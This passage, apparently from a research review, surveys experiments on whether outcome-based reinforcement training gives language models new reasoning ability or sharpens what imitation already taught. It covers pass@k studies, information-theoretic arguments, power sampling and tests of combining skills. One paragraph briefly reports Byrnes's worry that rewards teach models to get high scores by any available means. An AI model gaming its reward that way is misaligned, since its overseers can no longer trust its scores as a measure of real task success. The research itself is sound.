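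The mathematics counts need some caution because Wu and colleagues checked only final answers. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. Random guessing would almost certainly hit every AIME answer in that many attempts, so the starting model may have guessed the answers to some of the problems that only it solved. This concern does not apply to tasks such as graph colouring, where lucky answers are much rarer.

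### Discovery and sharpening in a trillion-parameter model

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the DeepSeek-R1-Zero experiment with a model of one trillion parameters, of which 63 billion are active for any one token. After 3,600 steps of outcome training from a base model, it solved 89.1% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt. A version with 104 billion parameters learned more slowly and reached only 71.7% after 5,200 steps.

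Tang and colleagues also tracked pass@1024 early in training. It rose at first and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept rising. They conclude that each side had described part of the same process. The model first learns to find solutions that the base model almost never produced, and then takes much longer to become reliable on the problems it can now sometimes solve. Unlike the smaller models in most other studies, this one showed no later fall in pass@1024.

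The rise at the start is good evidence that outcome training can extend what a model solves in a practical number of attempts, but it's less clear what the model learned. Tang and colleagues report that the base model rarely wrote out its reasoning step by step, and that they designed the first stage of training to encourage it to do so. They also raised the limit on answer length in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. The model may therefore have learned mainly to reason at length, which let it use methods it already had. That would still be a real gain in ability, but closer to step composition than to inventing new mathematics.

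Tang and colleagues call knowledge from pre-training a "rigid upper bound", and write that outcome training cannot teach a model a proof technique absent from the base model's training data. Their experiments do not test this directly. AlphaGo Zero shows that this limit doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general, because it learned from results alone. But its games always had a winner, whereas GRPO has nothing to learn from when all 16 answers to a mathematics problem are wrong.

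### Why training loses solutions

GRPO's need for at least one success also helps explain why trained models lose the ability to solve some problems. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces no right answer in 92.3% of groups of eight. Yet given 256 attempts, the model would solve it at least once 92% of the time. In 20 passes through the training problems, only one or two of the groups for that problem would contain a right answer.

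Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the model's weights. These changes favour the approaches that succeed most often on those problems, and can make the rare solution still rarer before training can reinforce it. The paper tests a remedy on Qwen2.5-7B. When none of eight attempts by the base model succeeds, training applies no reward to that problem and penalizes the model for moving away from the base model's answers. In three training runs, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and the number of problems solved with many attempts, compared with ordinary GRPO. The method preserves existing solutions and is not meant to find new ones.

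*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* measured the losses over 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Between the fifth pass and the last, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder tests of new problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The later training therefore made the model's rare solutions harder to find.

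The study then followed 976 problems not used in training. The base model failed 265 of them in all 256 attempts. By the end of training, the model could solve 38 of these, but it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 that the base model could solve.

Some of these changes are due to chance. If a problem's true success rate had not changed, each right answer would be equally likely to appear before or after training, and five right answers would all appear after training only about 3% of the time. Five is therefore a reasonable threshold for a real change. Only 3 of the 38 gained problems had five or more right answers after training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had five or more before it, so the losses are better established than the gains. However, a larger number of problems became solvable for a while and then dropped out again, with 70 of the 265 counting as solvable after two passes.

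A second experiment is stronger evidence that training can add solutions. It updated the model only on problems where all eight of its current attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder tests. GRPO's formula would make these updates impossible because it scores each attempt relative to the rest of its group. The experiment instead gave every wrong attempt a reward of −1, which makes the attempted solutions less likely and leaves more probability for others.

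The model could have solved many of the problems in that experiment given more attempts. A model with a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts will still fail all of its first eight attempts 87% of the time. The study's full method weights problems by how much the model can still improve on them, and its effect on pass@256 varied by test. It raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, or three more problems out of 30, but the change on three larger tests was between zero and 0.4 points. Mostly the method prevented the losses that ordinary training causes, while keeping most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy.

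### Getting a signal from hard problems

Models learn hard problems slowly even when they occasionally solve them. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to primacy bias, a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first.

They first showed the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. During pre-training, some digits were much more common than others. When they then trained the network with GRPO, its pass@k eventually fell, whichever digits they emphasized. Training on the rare digits helped at first, but the network gradually forgot the common ones. A network that started GRPO from random weights did not show this decline.

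They then looked for the same bias in language models by measuring how far outcome training had moved several published models. They used a linear approximation, which treats the effect of each change in the weights as fixed by the original network. It predicted the outputs of the outcome-trained models almost exactly, with a KL divergence between 0.04 and 0.13. For two models trained to imitate solutions, the divergences were 12.7 and 17.9. This suggests that outcome training mostly reuses features the network already has. The comparison is not quite fair, because the imitation runs may have involved more training.

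The team also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps on different parts of a mathematics training set. The hard problems were those the model rarely solved, excluding any it still could not solve after training. The table gives pass@128 on three other sets of problems.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
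| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems alone largely avoided the losses, although its gains over the starting model were about a point or less. When Nguyen and colleagues extended this training to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell as the model forgot easier problems. But pass@128 rose steadily on the test problems that the starting model had never solved, an improvement that the overall figure hid. This may explain why ProRL found more new solutions in puzzles than other teams had found in mathematics, since a model that starts out bad at a task has few easy successes to forget.

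A developer can also supply correct solutions that the model does not find itself. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find the limit of a model's ability. They then chose 20 problems near that limit, half just within reach and half just beyond it, and trained the model on solutions written by a stronger model. After this short imitation stage, they applied ordinary GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times.

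Across five models with seven or eight billion parameters, the curriculum raised pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 by an average of 9.8 points. Ordinary outcome training lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, but the effect varied widely. On AIME 2025, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did, and lowered Llama 3.1's from 20% to 10%.

Cai and colleagues show that a few dozen well-chosen problems with worked solutions can help outcome training continue where it would otherwise stall. But the worked solutions came from a stronger model, so the new solutions did not come from outcomes alone, and the main comparison does not include a model trained only to imitate the stronger model's solutions. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge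 proofs, solved no AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt and only 16.7% in 256 attempts. A short limit on answer length may have cut off much of its reasoning. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish within the limit.

### How far the evidence reaches

These experiments make the strongest claim on either side hard to defend. Outcome training makes some problems practical to solve, most clearly in contest programming, in certain puzzles and at the start of the trillion-parameter run. But given hundreds or thousands of attempts, the starting model could already produce many of the solutions that training makes reliable, so Christiano's side and Yudkowsky's can both still cite the results.

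The small size of the models studied limits how far these results generalize. Wen and colleagues note that most studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters, because outcome training is expensive, and several of the most detailed ones use seven billion or fewer. The overtraining study also used only one set of training problems and a single run of each method. Ring-Zero is the main exception on size, and its pass@1024 rose without falling back, unlike that of the small models. Studies of small models may therefore understate what outcome training can add. But a larger model can also start with more rare solutions, which would make it harder to show that any particular one was new.

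The leading laboratories have not published comparable measurements for their largest training runs. Outsiders can see how well the finished models perform, but they can't sample the base models thousands of times on the same problems to find out which ones the models could solve before reinforcement training.

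## How much of a reasoning model's ability comes from imitation?

Pass@k shows what outcome training adds to a base model, but not where the base model's own ability came from. A base model has already learned a great deal by imitating human writing, and any account of where a reasoning model's ability comes from has to include that. Steven Byrnes, who gave the example of the 20-step problem, argued in July 2026 that language models still get most of their ability from imitation, meaning both predicting ordinary text and later training on worked examples.

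In his clearest example, Byrnes compares how much each kind of training raises the chance of success. Suppose random text solves a problem once in 10^100 attempts, a base model once in 1,000, and the model after outcome training nine times in ten. Imitation then makes success 10^97 times as likely, a gain of 322 bits, and outcome training makes it another 900 times as likely, a gain of just under 10 bits. The numbers are invented, but random text almost never solves anything, so nearly any realistic choice gives a similar result. Byrnes does not dismiss the last 10 bits, because a model that works once in a thousand tries is of little use.

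He also points out that most reasoning models still write their chains of thought in recognisable prose, although DeepSeek-R1-Zero did start mixing English with Chinese. A reward for the final answer does not depend on whether anyone can read the reasoning, so a model shaped mainly by rewards should drift towards text that looks like nonsense to people. Readable reasoning is weaker evidence than the comparison of probabilities, because a model's internal computation could change a lot while it still writes ordinary sentences.

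Byrnes contrasts this with AlphaZero, which built its knowledge of Go from results alone. He has seen nothing comparable from outcome training on language models, where the knowledge comes from human text and the rewards adjust how the model uses it. He cares about the difference because he expects imitation to produce roughly human habits, including bad ones, and rewards to teach a model to get a high score by any available means. Yudkowsky has a similar worry. Byrnes thinks rewards contribute relatively little to today's models, but he finds it a bad sign that this small contribution already causes visible problems.

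### At most one bit per attempt

Part of Byrnes's case rests on calculations by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Ord compares how much a model can learn from each token in text prediction and in reinforcement learning. In text prediction, the model is shown the correct next token every time. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but much of any text is predictable, so Ord estimates that each token provides only about 3 bits for most of training. As a check, he divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's parameters, about 3 × 10^13 bits, by the roughly 10^13 tokens it learned from, and again gets about 3 bits per token.

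With a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a whole attempt and receives one verdict. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information in the verdict, in bits, is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit of information per attempt if the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits if it succeeds 90% of the time and 0.08 bits if it succeeds 1% of the time, because a predictable result provides little information. Ord estimates that a typical attempt by an early reasoning model takes over 10,000 tokens, and that an attempt at a long software task takes perhaps a million. At those lengths, the reward provides at most a ten-thousandth or a millionth of a bit per token.

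In reinforcement training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, each yielding at most one bit about whether the answer was right, or roughly 670 kilobytes in total. Its base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. At 3 bits per token, that is about eight million times as much information.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less. He adds that partial credit would let a reward carry more than one bit, and that information varies in value. A verdict on a task nearly always helps with that task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment helps with almost nothing. His main conclusion is that reward training will probably produce great skill in the tasks it covers, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with earlier, larger language models.

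### Why a few bits can go a long way

Training on those 670 kilobytes of verdicts raised DeepSeek's model from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. The amount of information in a training signal is therefore a poor guide to how much the signal improves a model.

One reason is that the model writes the solution itself, using what it learned from text, and the verdict determines only whether training makes that solution more or less likely. A one-bit verdict can therefore change the probabilities of 10,000 tokens at once. Useful habits can also take few bits to store: a rule to check the answer before finishing takes fewer than a list of every country's capital, but it helps with far more problems.

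Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who at first found Ord's reasoning persuasive, now thinks text prediction and outcome training give a model different kinds of information. Text prediction gives it information about every detail of a text, and most details have little to do with whether an argument succeeds. A reward depends only on success, so it provides much less information but also much less noise. Millidge thinks this explains why outcome training can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps.

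As support, Millidge notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts generally works less well than outcome training, even though it gives the model feedback on every token. Another possible explanation for that result is that methods such as GRPO also train on failed attempts, while this kind of imitation uses only the successful ones.

In Millidge's account, most of a reasoning model's ability still comes from imitation. He accepts that rewards carry too little information to teach a model language, and that they work only if the base model already succeeds sometimes. Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model imitates text that resembles the behaviour they later want to reward.

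### What text-prediction scores leave out

The leading laboratories have recently argued about a practical version of this question. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a view close to Byrnes's. He writes that the many methods of modern AI are "mostly harnessing the intelligence" that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He proposes using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, to compare models and inform shared safety standards. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss.

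OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. So if imitation is the main source of ability, that source has recently grown much faster than before.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it cannot reflect anything that reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, gives the loss and a general capability score for several OpenAI models.

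| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o at predicting text and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though it was hardly any better at predicting text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same prediction loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

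The comparison does not isolate the effect of rewards, because reasoning models also use more computation when they answer, and training after pretraining usually includes some imitation. The timing of progress is also suggestive. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began to improve almost twice as fast in April 2024, which roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

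Kaplan and Byrnes can both be right, because Kaplan's figures compare models that all predict text well, while Byrnes counts everything a model has learned since it started from random weights. Kaplan's comparison is more useful for deciding where to spend the next month's computing budget. It also matters for safety, because Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

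### Sharpening a base model without rewards

Scores for finished commercial models cannot separate the effects of imitation and rewards, because their developers changed several things at once. Experiments on small open models can do more to separate them. If outcome training mostly makes the base model's favoured answers more likely, a program that does this directly should achieve much the same gain without rewards. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They raised the probability p of each complete text to a power α, then rescaled the results to add up to 1, which gives the power distribution, written p^α.

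Suppose a model has two possible answers, A with a probability of 60% and B with 40%. Raising each probability to the power α = 4 gives 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 for A and 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 for B, which rescale to 83.5% and 16.5%. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it makes the model much more accurate if A is right and much less accurate if B is right.

Lowering the sampling temperature is simpler, but it sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model chooses first step A with a probability of 60% and first step B with 40%. A leads to two different solutions, each with an overall probability of 30%, while B always leads to the same solution. A temperature of 0.25 favours A by 83.5% to 16.5%, because it sharpens the probabilities of the first step without taking into account what follows. The power distribution sharpens the probabilities of complete solutions. B's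 solution gets a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and each of A's gets 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, so B's probability rises to 61%. Sharpening whole texts therefore favours steps after which the model assigns most of the probability to a few continuations.

Nobody can compute p^α exactly for long texts, because the rescaling involves every possible text. Karan and Du's program approximates it by repeatedly picking a random point in the text so far, generating a new continuation from there with the model, and choosing whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities of the old and new versions. On MATH-500, this took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, the HumanEval programming tasks, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

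| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, lowering the temperature alone produced two thirds of GRPO's gain, and power sampling produced 87% of it. On programming, which the GRPO training did not cover, power sampling did better than GRPO. This is good evidence that most of the ability this GRPO run brought out was already in the base model. But GRPO was a weak comparison for another model in the study, Phi-3.5-mini, where it raised MATH-500 accuracy only from 40.0% to 40.6% and made programming worse.

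Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove that the accuracy gain from sharpening depends on how closely the model's confidence in a text tracks whether that text is correct. Ideal reward training with a drift penalty weights each text y by p₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β), where p₀(y) is the base model's probability of the text. If the reward R(y) is log p₀(y), this weight becomes p₀(y)^(1 + 1/β), which is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. Power sampling therefore targets the same distribution as reinforcement learning that uses the model's own confidence as the reward instead of a verifier.

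According to Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, the power samplers in use mostly keep the candidates to which the model assigns the highest probability, rather than really sampling from p^α. A simple form of best-of-n, which regularly drops the less probable partial solutions and copies the more probable ones, did almost as well. It scored 70.0% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for one power sampler and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

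Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match p^α more faithfully, which helped one model and did little for another. The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into very short answers, because a short text usually has a higher probability than a long one. The benefit therefore comes from selecting probable text, which can make answers worse if taken too far.

A developer can also train a model on such a sampler's output. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) did this without reference answers in *Sharpen Without Search*. Their sampler used 16 candidates per question and raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 66.8% to 79.2% on 250 problems from MATH-500. After training, the model scored 78.4% with a single answer per question. This closely resembles a round of amplification and distillation. However, running the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 points, so the model would have had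 little left to learn from a second round.

In a small comparison starting from a different base model, this training also scored about four points higher than GRPO on MATH-500, though the difference was between one and two standard errors. In 39% of GRPO's groups, every answer received the same reward, so GRPO learned nothing from them. The method added another nine points when applied to a model that GRPO had already trained. A good part of the gain that people credit to outcome training on such problems therefore seems to be achievable without checking outcomes.

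### Borrowing one token in 25

Sharpening did not help with harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They then tried to get the same gain from the base model by other means, including power sampling. On the 2024 problems, power sampling scored 9.6%, compared with 16.7% when the model always took the most probable token. On the 2025 problems, the two methods were about equal, at 13.8% and 13.3%. Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of solutions that ended without a final answer, from 12.2% to 22.4%.

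Inserting a few of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solution worked far better. At each position, a program compared the two models' most probable next tokens. When they differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, the program inserted the trained model's token and the base model continued from there. At all other positions, the base model sampled its next token as usual.

| Method, on all 120 problems | Accuracy | Share of GRPO's gain |
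|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with its own most probable token at each disagreement | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model with the trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model usually opens with "Alright, I have this problem", whereas the base model often starts calculating at once. Making the base model start with the single word "Alright" produced about a third of GRPO's gain, with no further help from the trained model. The base model could evidently reason better than it usually did once it was started on the right kind of text. This result comes from one small model, but the finding about borrowed tokens is more general, since that method recovered between 86% and all of the gain for three pairs of models on MATH-500.

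The 4% figure is a poor measure of how much outcome training contributes, because the trained model processed the whole solution so far at every step and determined both where to intervene and what to write. Similarly, a grandmaster's advice on two of a chess player's 50 moves may turn a loss into a win.

The mixed solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so about 250 tokens in each came from the trained model. If the base model had an even chance of writing the same token at each of those points, it would make all 250 choices by itself about once in 10^75 attempts. Most of these choices probably did not matter much. In successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, three quarters of the changes were ordinary differences in wording. The experiment does not show how many of the rest were essential.

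Zhang and colleagues also tested whether simple rules could replace the trained model's judgement. The trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per solution and often goes on to check its work. When a rule made the base model write "Wait" at points where the trained model tended to write it, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Copying the habit is not enough, because "Wait" can interrupt sound reasoning as well as start a useful check.

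With 256 attempts per problem, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the problems at least once, which fits the earlier pass@k results, while the mixture of the two solved 67.5%. The mixture's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Outcome training can therefore teach useful choices even if the trained model, on its own, solves no more problems than the base model.

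### Knowing how to reason and knowing when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result by changing activations inside the network. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, they sorted the sentences in reasoning models' chains of thought into types of behaviour, such as recalling a fact or going back to try another approach. For each type, they found a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the behaviour more likely when added to a base model's activations.

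They then built a hybrid in which the reasoning model selected the type of step that should come next and the base model wrote the text with the matching vector applied. Without any change to the base model's weights, the hybrid closed up to 91% of the gap between the two models on school and competition mathematics. It used the vectors on only 12% of tokens.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the reasoning behaviours and that outcome training mainly teaches when to use them. In their experiment, the timing still came from the reasoning model, as did the borrowed tokens in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Knowing when to give up on an approach may be most of the difference between a good mathematician and a student who has read the same books. These experiments therefore support Byrnes's view of where the reasoning steps come from, but they also indicate that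 outcome training is important for choosing among them.

### Copying a reasoning model's work

If a model mainly needs to learn when to take which step, it might also learn this from examples. Three well-known projects trained models to imitate a reasoning model's chains of thought, without using rewards. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey – Part 2*, used tens of thousands of examples obtained with the help of OpenAI's o1. The resulting model beat o1-preview, an early release of o1, on AIME problems.

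Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed far fewer examples in *s1*. They chose 1,000 difficult and varied questions and collected chains of thought for them from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. It also gave one of the same base models more than 10,000 steps of outcome training, so the two methods can be compared directly on that model. All the models below are versions of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters.

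| Training | AIME 2024, one attempt |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-following model | 26.7% |
| The same model after imitating 1,000 Gemini solutions (s1) | 50.0% |
| Base model after DeepSeek's outcome training | 47.0% |
| Base model after imitating about 800,000 DeepSeek-R1 examples | 72.6% |

For a model of this size, imitating a stronger model worked much better than learning from rewards directly. The 1,000 examples used to train s1 can hardly have taught it much new mathematics. More likely, they taught it to use what it had already learned in longer and more careful chains of thought. The copied solutions did not all have to be correct, since only a little over half reached the right answer.

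The s1 project also contrasts with Zhang and colleagues' failed rule. When s1 was about to stop thinking, its developers could add the word "Wait" to make it continue, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 56.7%. The two cases differed in timing and in the model used, and s1 had already been trained on examples of what a reasoner does after pausing to check.

These projects show that a model can acquire strong reasoning by imitation alone, but not that imitation alone can produce such reasoning in the first place, because the teachers were trained with reinforcement learning. For this reason, Byrnes counts such copying as reinforcement learning, even though the student only predicts text. Copying is also limited, as Huang, Zou and colleagues acknowledged, because a developer who already has the strongest model has no better one to copy.

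The same problem may now affect the base models in these experiments. Recent training text contains a lot of writing by language models, including reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that takes opening cues such as "Alright" from training data. If Qwen3's base model learned from the output of reasoning models that "Alright" introduces a long and careful solution, then some of the ability the word brings out originally came from outcome training in another model.

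## Where does the ability to combine skills come from?

If training text already contains output from reasoning models, tests on ordinary mathematics cannot cleanly separate what a model learned by imitation from what it learned through rewards. Several research groups have therefore invented skills that appear in no text, taught a model each skill separately, and tested it on combinations. They want to find out whether a model that performs each skill reliably can combine them, as step composition predicts, or whether training must also reward the whole combination.

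### Functions with meaningless names

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them names, such as func_16, that don't reveal what they do. func_16 removes adjacent repeated letters, so it turns "tiheass" into "tiheas". If a problem then applies a function that doubles a string, the answer is "tiheastiheas". Problems with one function are Level 1, those with two nested functions are Level 2, and so on.

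Yuan and colleagues first showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function's code and had it work out the result for a given string. They kept its correct answers, deleted the code from the questions, and trained the model to imitate the answers, so it had to memorize what each named function did. They then split the functions into two groups, trained the model further on one, and tested it on combinations of functions from the other.

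| Further training | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome training on single functions | under 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Imitation of right answers to Level 2 problems | 15% | 2.6% at most | – |
| Outcome training on Level 2 problems | 64% | 27–30% | about 15% |

Outcome training on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%. If the errors in a chain were independent, the model should have solved about 81% of Level 2 problems and 73% of Level 3 problems. It solved far fewer, so mistakes on individual functions do not explain the failure. On Level 3 problems, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its answers, for example by analysing only one function, and misread how the functions fitted together in over a third. After outcome training on pairs of functions, it no longer ignored the combination, and its most common error was getting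 a single function wrong.

So the model needed a reward for the whole combination at Level 2. But it also became much better at chains of three and four functions, for which it had never received a reward. At Level 5, a model trained on Levels 1 and 2 led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues had found that such leads shrink as the number of attempts grows.

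It's less clear how new chaining was to Llama. Its original training data must have included a lot of code with nested function calls, and it may have lost the habit of chaining during training on some 116,000 answers about single functions. Outcome training on pairs would then have restored an old ability. Testing the original model on nested functions, with their code in the prompt, would help settle this.

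Whatever its origin, the habit carried over to Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. When the model had already learned the basic steps of Countdown, outcome training on strings alone raised its accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%. A model that had not learned those steps failed completely.

### Why copying right answers was not enough

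The imitation run in the table also selected on outcomes, because the model copied only answers that had passed the check. So the gap between 15% and 64% does not measure the effect of outcome selection itself. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) helps explain why the two ways of using the same check led to such different results.

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented grammar whose rules replace one piece of a string with another. For example, one rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another might turn "bc" into "a". The model had to reduce a long string to the right single letter, and was rewarded only for that final letter. Its answers were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time, so it needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" into "a" in a single step.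 The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check whether each shortcut was valid.

Before outcome training, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts. After outcome training, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The model began using valid shortcuts more widely after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about 12,500 it used them more often than the basic rules. After finding a shortcut, it increasingly reused it on other problems.

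A second model, trained to imitate its own successful answers, improved faster at first but then plateaued. It tried many shortcuts too, but most were invalid. An answer can contain an invalid shortcut and still end with the right letter, in which case the model is trained to imitate the shortcut along with the rest of the answer. GRPO makes an invalid shortcut rarer if the shortcut is more common in failed attempts at a problem than in successful ones.

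Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, showed a similar result when simplifying Boolean circuits. After GRPO, it could find valid compressed solutions in 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. This is good evidence that outcome training can build a new procedure from old steps. However, the small transformer had learned its rules from long chains in which each step's result was the input to the next. When Abdulsalam and colleagues varied this early training, the shortcuts that emerged later also changed.

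### Facts from memory and facts from the prompt

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied a more natural combination. They generated biographies of invented people, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to memorize some of the facts, and supplied others in the prompt. In one example, the model must give the occupation of the business partner of Global View's chief editor. The editor's name is in the prompt, but the model has to recall who the business partner is and what that person does.

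One version of the model learned by imitating answers to about 181,000 combined questions. Another imitated answers to questions that needed only memory or only the prompt. The table gives both versions' accuracy on combined questions.

| Imitation training | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
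| Separate skills only | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |

Cheng and colleagues take the fall from 90% to 18% as evidence that imitation relies on memorizing. But the 18% applies only to chains with a relation, such as "advisor", that appeared in no training question. A table in their appendix gives 7.8% for this case, so the exact figure is uncertain. On new combinations of familiar relations, the model scored 76%, so imitation had taught it a good deal about combining relations.

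They then gave several versions of the model the same outcome training on 12,800 combined questions. The version that had learned both separate skills nearly doubled its scores. Versions that had learned only one of the skills improved much less, and those that had started by imitating combined questions hardly improved at all. On chains with unfamiliar relations, outcome training that started from the separate skills did more than twice as well as further imitation on the same questions.

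Outcome training therefore closed the gap only when the model had learned both skills first. Each skill already involved several steps, because the questions that relied on memory alone or the prompt alone also required following chains of two to five relations. The model knew how to follow a chain and had to learn to switch between two sources of facts. Its errors changed accordingly. Among the questions it got wrong both before and after outcome training, 86% of the failures before training concerned facts from the prompt, and they came on average less than a fifth of the way along the chain. After training, 70% concerned remembered facts, and the average failure came almost three quarters of the way along.

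### Cases where outcome training did not produce combination

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found that outcome training can fail to combine skills the model already has. The researchers represented the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic modulo 11 with them. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers then used outcome training on chains of three to five such problems, where each problem after the first depended on the previous answer.

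Outcome training substantially improved the model on longer chains if it had earlier imitated solutions to two-part chains, but brought no improvement if it had imitated solutions only to single problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this finding is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

Another experiment tested whether outcome training could teach a model a method it lacked. A model can solve these problems forwards, by carrying out the operations, or backwards, by undoing them from the result. One version was trained to imitate only forward solutions, another only backward solutions, and a third a random mixture. After outcome training on longer problems, the mixed version's accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.7%, largely because it learned which method suits which problem. The forward-only version never devised the backward method, and its accuracy on problems that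 called for working backwards remained at about 11%.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar obstacle with strings. On chains of four functions, direct outcome training stayed below 3% accuracy even after 80 million tokens. When a model first imitated combined examples, it reached about 40%, and outcome training then raised it to about 50%. On chains of functions that leave the string's length unchanged, the corresponding figures were 48% and 61%.

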